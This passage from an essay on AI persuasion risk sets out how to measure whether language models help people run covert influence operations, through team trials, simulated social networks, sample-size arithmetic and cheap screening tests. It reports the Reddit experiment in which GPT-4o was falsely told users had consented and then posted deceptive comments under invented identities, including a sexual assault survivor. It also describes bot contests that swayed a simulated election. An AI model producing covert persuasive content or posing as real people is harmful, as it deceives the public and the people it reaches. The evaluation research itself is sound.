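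Researchers could score targeting plans without contacting any voters, by using a finished experiment in which thousands of people saw either a persuasive message or a neutral one. They would give each operator all the data about those people except the results, and the operator would choose the tenth of the sample most worth contacting. If the message moved the whole sample by 4 percentage points and the chosen tenth by 7, the plan gained 3 percentage points.

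Whether a person improves on the model can depend on cost. A supervisor who earned $20 an hour and checked eight conversations an hour would add $2.50 to the $3.68 that Chen and colleagues estimated for each chatbot conversation. If 5% of listeners stay persuaded, each one costs $74 with the model alone and $124 with the supervisor. The supervisor would have to raise the share who stay persuaded to 8.4% to bring the cost back down to $74.

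To measure detection, researchers would have to show moderators whole sets of accounts, because repeated phrasing can't be seen in a single post. The moderators should search a mixture of the operators' accounts and genuine ones, and the researchers should count false alarms as well as catches, since a moderator who flagged every account would catch all the fake ones. The researchers would also have to keep some details private, because a full description of which team escaped detection, and how, would help real operators.

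Persistence takes more participants to measure than any other outcome. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about a seventh of the models' effect was left after ten months, and detecting an effect that small takes about 46 times as many participants as detecting the original one. About 69% of the listeners in the policy experiments answered again, so an evaluation would also have to start with more people than it needs at the end.

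### What the Reddit experiment shows about live platforms

A live platform would give more realistic results, but the people on it haven't agreed to take part. The Zurich researchers used GPT-4o to post 1,783 comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView over four months without telling anyone. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, they falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit* reported that one of the identities the model invented was that of a sexual assault survivor.

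The university's ethics committee had told the researchers beforehand that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. The committee later formally warned the project's leader, though it judged the risks to users minimal. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued, in an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, that the subject was important enough to justify doing so.

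The forum's moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish their results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The experiment failed even on its own terms, because it deceived people to learn something important and other researchers can't properly check what it found.

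Some outcomes can't be tested ethically in this way at all:

- how long fake accounts survive a platform's real moderation
- how many unsuspecting strangers reply to them
- whether a targeting plan works on real, named people
- whether a covert campaign changes an election

Each would require the researchers to run an actual influence operation. A successful test would also deceive people whom nobody could trace and debrief, including those who read the comments without replying.

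Honest campaigns can supply some of the missing evidence. The shampoo advertisements on Weibo and the think tank's advertisements on X ran openly for real sponsors and reached people who hadn't volunteered for a study. A charity could likewise let several teams write its advertisements and compare how many people respond. This would measure whether teams are better than a model at getting attention, but not whether they are better at hiding who they are. The best source on the survival of fake accounts would be the platforms' records of operations they have already removed.

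### Simulated platforms

A simulated social network lets researchers test distribution without deceiving the public. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026), in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, built one with 1,000 AI agents. They varied the share of hostile accounts from 0% to 45% and ran each version five times. They measured reach as the share of ordinary agents that saw at least one hostile post, and measured belief change by questioning the agents before and after.

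The hostile accounts used three strategies. When they introduced a new story, they had to make up about 30% of the network to reach more than 80% of ordinary agents. When they amplified a story that was already popular, they usually reached that many even as 4% of the network, but beliefs moved only slightly more than they would have anyway. Replying to a popular story with a counter-message changed beliefs the most. Because the strategy with the best reach was not the most persuasive, an evaluator who measured only reach or only belief change could misjudge which strategy was more dangerous.

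However, each strategy had a different topic, so the topics may explain some of the differences. The "beliefs" were a language model's answers on behalf of invented people, and the experiment did not show that real people would answer the same way. The hostile accounts followed fixed routines, so no operator's skill could affect the results.

*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a student contest in Australia that did put people in charge of the AI. In the contest, 108 teams from 18 universities built AI bots to influence an election in a fictional country. Over four weeks, each team could run up to 41 accounts on an invented social network. The electorate was 4,000 simulated citizens, each with a job, opinions and a political leaning that could change with what they read. The teams' bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the network.

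Part of a team's score depended on changing the citizens' opinions and part on likes and reposts. Some teams dropped plans for subtle persuasion and switched to spam when they saw that posting more raised their scores. But *Inside the cyber competition that trains students to detect* (Mackey-Laws, 2025) reports that the winners targeted undecided voters with both positive and negative messages. A test in which each participant reads one message would not have revealed either choice. A trial that used such a platform should reward operators for changing opinions and give less and less credit for each extra post.

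The left-leaning candidate narrowly won. When the organisers ran the election again without the bots, the other candidate won, with a swing of 1.78%. Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative* (2026) concludes that the students' campaign changed the result, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The organisers had divided the teams evenly between the candidates, so much of their effort probably cancelled out, and the swing can't measure how persuasive either side was. The organisers also report only one run of each version. If each of the 4,000 votes had been as uncertain as a coin toss, two identical elections would have differed by more than one percentage point over a third of the time.

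The contest also can't measure uplift because every team had AI. To measure it, the organisers could give some teams a new model, some an open-weight model and some none. They could also run a separate copy of the country for each team, because teams that share an electorate affect each other's results. For example, some contestants gained influence just by posting while their rivals were offline.

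Taking part in the contest may also have changed the students. Beforehand, they mostly agreed that they would feel guilt, shame or regret about deliberately spreading misinformation. Afterwards, they were typically neutral or mildly disagreed. The first survey had 256 respondents but the second had only 83, and there was no comparison group. Still, an ethics board reviewing a team trial should consider the effects on the operators as well as the audience, particularly if the trial gives professionals practice at covert persuasion.

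### Why the number of operators matters

Recruiting thousands of readers is cheap, which makes it tempting to hire a few operators and show their work to a huge audience. That doesn't work well. People who read the same operator's posts are not independent tests of the model, because they all share that operator's talent or lack of it. The standard correction is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

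effective audience = total audience / design effect

Here m is the number of readers per operator, and ρ (rho) is the share of the total variation in readers' ratings that comes from differences between operators. If operators were interchangeable, ρ would be 0 and each reader would count as one independent observation. The design effect is the factor by which grouping readers under operators reduces the effective number of readers.

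Suppose readers' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their opening opinions, and operators' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. Then ρ is 2² / 20², or 0.01. The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two groups that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Operators per group | Readers per operator | Readers per group | Design effect | Effective audience | Smallest detectable difference |
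|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 1,005 | 2.5 pp |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 6.0 | 1,670 | 1.9 pp |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 51.0 | 1,960 | 1.8 pp |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 5,030 | 1.1 pp |

With 20 operators, increasing the audience from 10,000 to 100,000 readers barely improves the precision of the estimate. Dividing the original 10,000 readers among 100 operators improves it much more. The effective audience can never exceed the number of operators divided by ρ. For 20 operators and a ρ of 0.01, that limit is 2,000, however many people read their posts.

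The right value of ρ is uncertain. Human persuaders in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues differed by only about 0.7 pp within each group. With the same 20-point spread in ratings, ρ would be about 0.001 and the design effect for 500 readers per operator only 1.6. People working with a model may differ more, because one may approve everything it writes while another rewrites every line. In the biology trial, participants' use of the models over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Researchers could run a pilot to estimate ρ before fixing the number of operators.

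Posts by the same operator also vary, so each operator should contribute several. Otherwise, one unlucky draft could make a good operator look bad. The model-alone group should likewise use several instructions, because the strengths and faults of an instruction affect every conversation that uses it. A test with one instruction and 50,000 listeners measures the effect of that instruction very precisely, but provides little evidence of how persuasive the model could be with another.

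In the invented results at the start, professionals gained 2 percentage points more from the new model than from the open one. With 100 readers per operator, detecting this would take about 32 professionals in each group. Detecting the novices' gain of 0.5 percentage points would take about 500 novices in each. Testing whether professionals gain more than novices would take twice as many operators per group as detecting a gain as large as that difference within one skill level. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total, so a typical study would be too small for most of these comparisons.

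### Cost, delay and unrepresentative recruits

The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A persuasion trial could be much cheaper because it needs no laboratory. With 32 operators in each of the six combinations of tools and skill, it would need 96 novices and 96 professionals. Hackenburg and colleagues paid members of the public £12 an hour and professional canvassers £140. At those rates, hiring the operators for an eight-hour day would cost about £117,000. Paying £3 each to 25,600 readers, including those in the model-alone and control groups, would bring the total to about £194,000 before staff and follow-up surveys. Detecting a difference of 1 percentage point instead of 2 would roughly quadruple that total.

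METR's essay argues that the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials well, rather than a shortage of money. It adds that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is easy once the participants are in place. This second argument is weaker for persuasion because each extra model needs its own operators and readers, which cost about £58,000 by the same calculation.

Delay is harder to overcome. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the biology trial was running. Participants received some of the new models partway through, so the result reflects a changing mix of models. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw a model start refusing tasks it had previously done, although its name hadn't changed. A developer can prevent this by giving researchers a frozen version.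 A downloaded open-weight model doesn't change, so researchers could include the same one in every trial as a baseline for comparing trials run years apart.

The model in a team trial may be obsolete by the time the trial is published. This matters less if the trial examines questions that will still be relevant to later models, such as whether professionals gain more than novices or whether supervision improves results enough to be worthwhile. The persuasion scores will soon be out of date, but the relationship between a model's score when tested alone and how much more persuasive it makes its users may hold for longer.

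Real propagandists won't volunteer for a trial, and the people who do may have less practice, weaker motives and more scruples. A few days' training and bonuses for results would help with the first two. In the biology trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, despite four hours of training. A real operation has months to discover what works, as well as accounts and followers that recruits can't bring. The result of a persuasion trial is therefore probably closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of what a real operation could achieve, especially if the recruits are novices.

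Recruits assigned to work without a model can also cheat, since opening a chatbot on a phone is easier than obtaining a drug that a trial withholds. Hong and colleagues issued locked-down laptops and phones, but four of the 76 people without models reported using AI occasionally. Some of the experts that Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Cheating would be less of a problem in a one-day trial in a supervised room than in one that lasted eight weeks.

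### A cheap test first

Given these objections, developers can't run a full team trial for every release, but they don't have to. METR's essay proposes large biology trials perhaps twice a year, with cheaper automatic tests for each model in between. If a trial found more danger than the tests had suggested, the developer could tighten its safeguards. This works only if the developer can still change or withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are published, anyone can keep a copy, so developers should run a team trial before an open-weight release.

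For persuasion, the cheap test would measure the model alone, much as developers do now, but would include some of the jobs that operators give it. An evaluator could check how persuasive the model is in conversation, how many of its drafts are usable in several languages, what it refuses to do and how well it runs accounts on a simulated platform. The evaluator would run a new team trial if a model did clearly better than the last one tried with a team, or if it had a new ability, such as managing many accounts unaided. After a few trials, the evaluator would know roughly how much a rise in the test score adds to what operators can do, and could decide how large a rise should prompt another trial.

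A persuasion screen with the same record as the instruction ratings in the weapons study by Gupta and colleagues would waste three team trials in four but miss nothing. Four cases are too few to establish how often a screen would miss something, and a miss is more serious than a wasted trial. A screen could miss a risk if the model helped operators in a way that nobody had thought to test, or refused the evaluator but not a persistent operator. Developers should therefore run some team trials on a fixed schedule even when the screen finds nothing, because otherwise they would have no way to discover what it misses.
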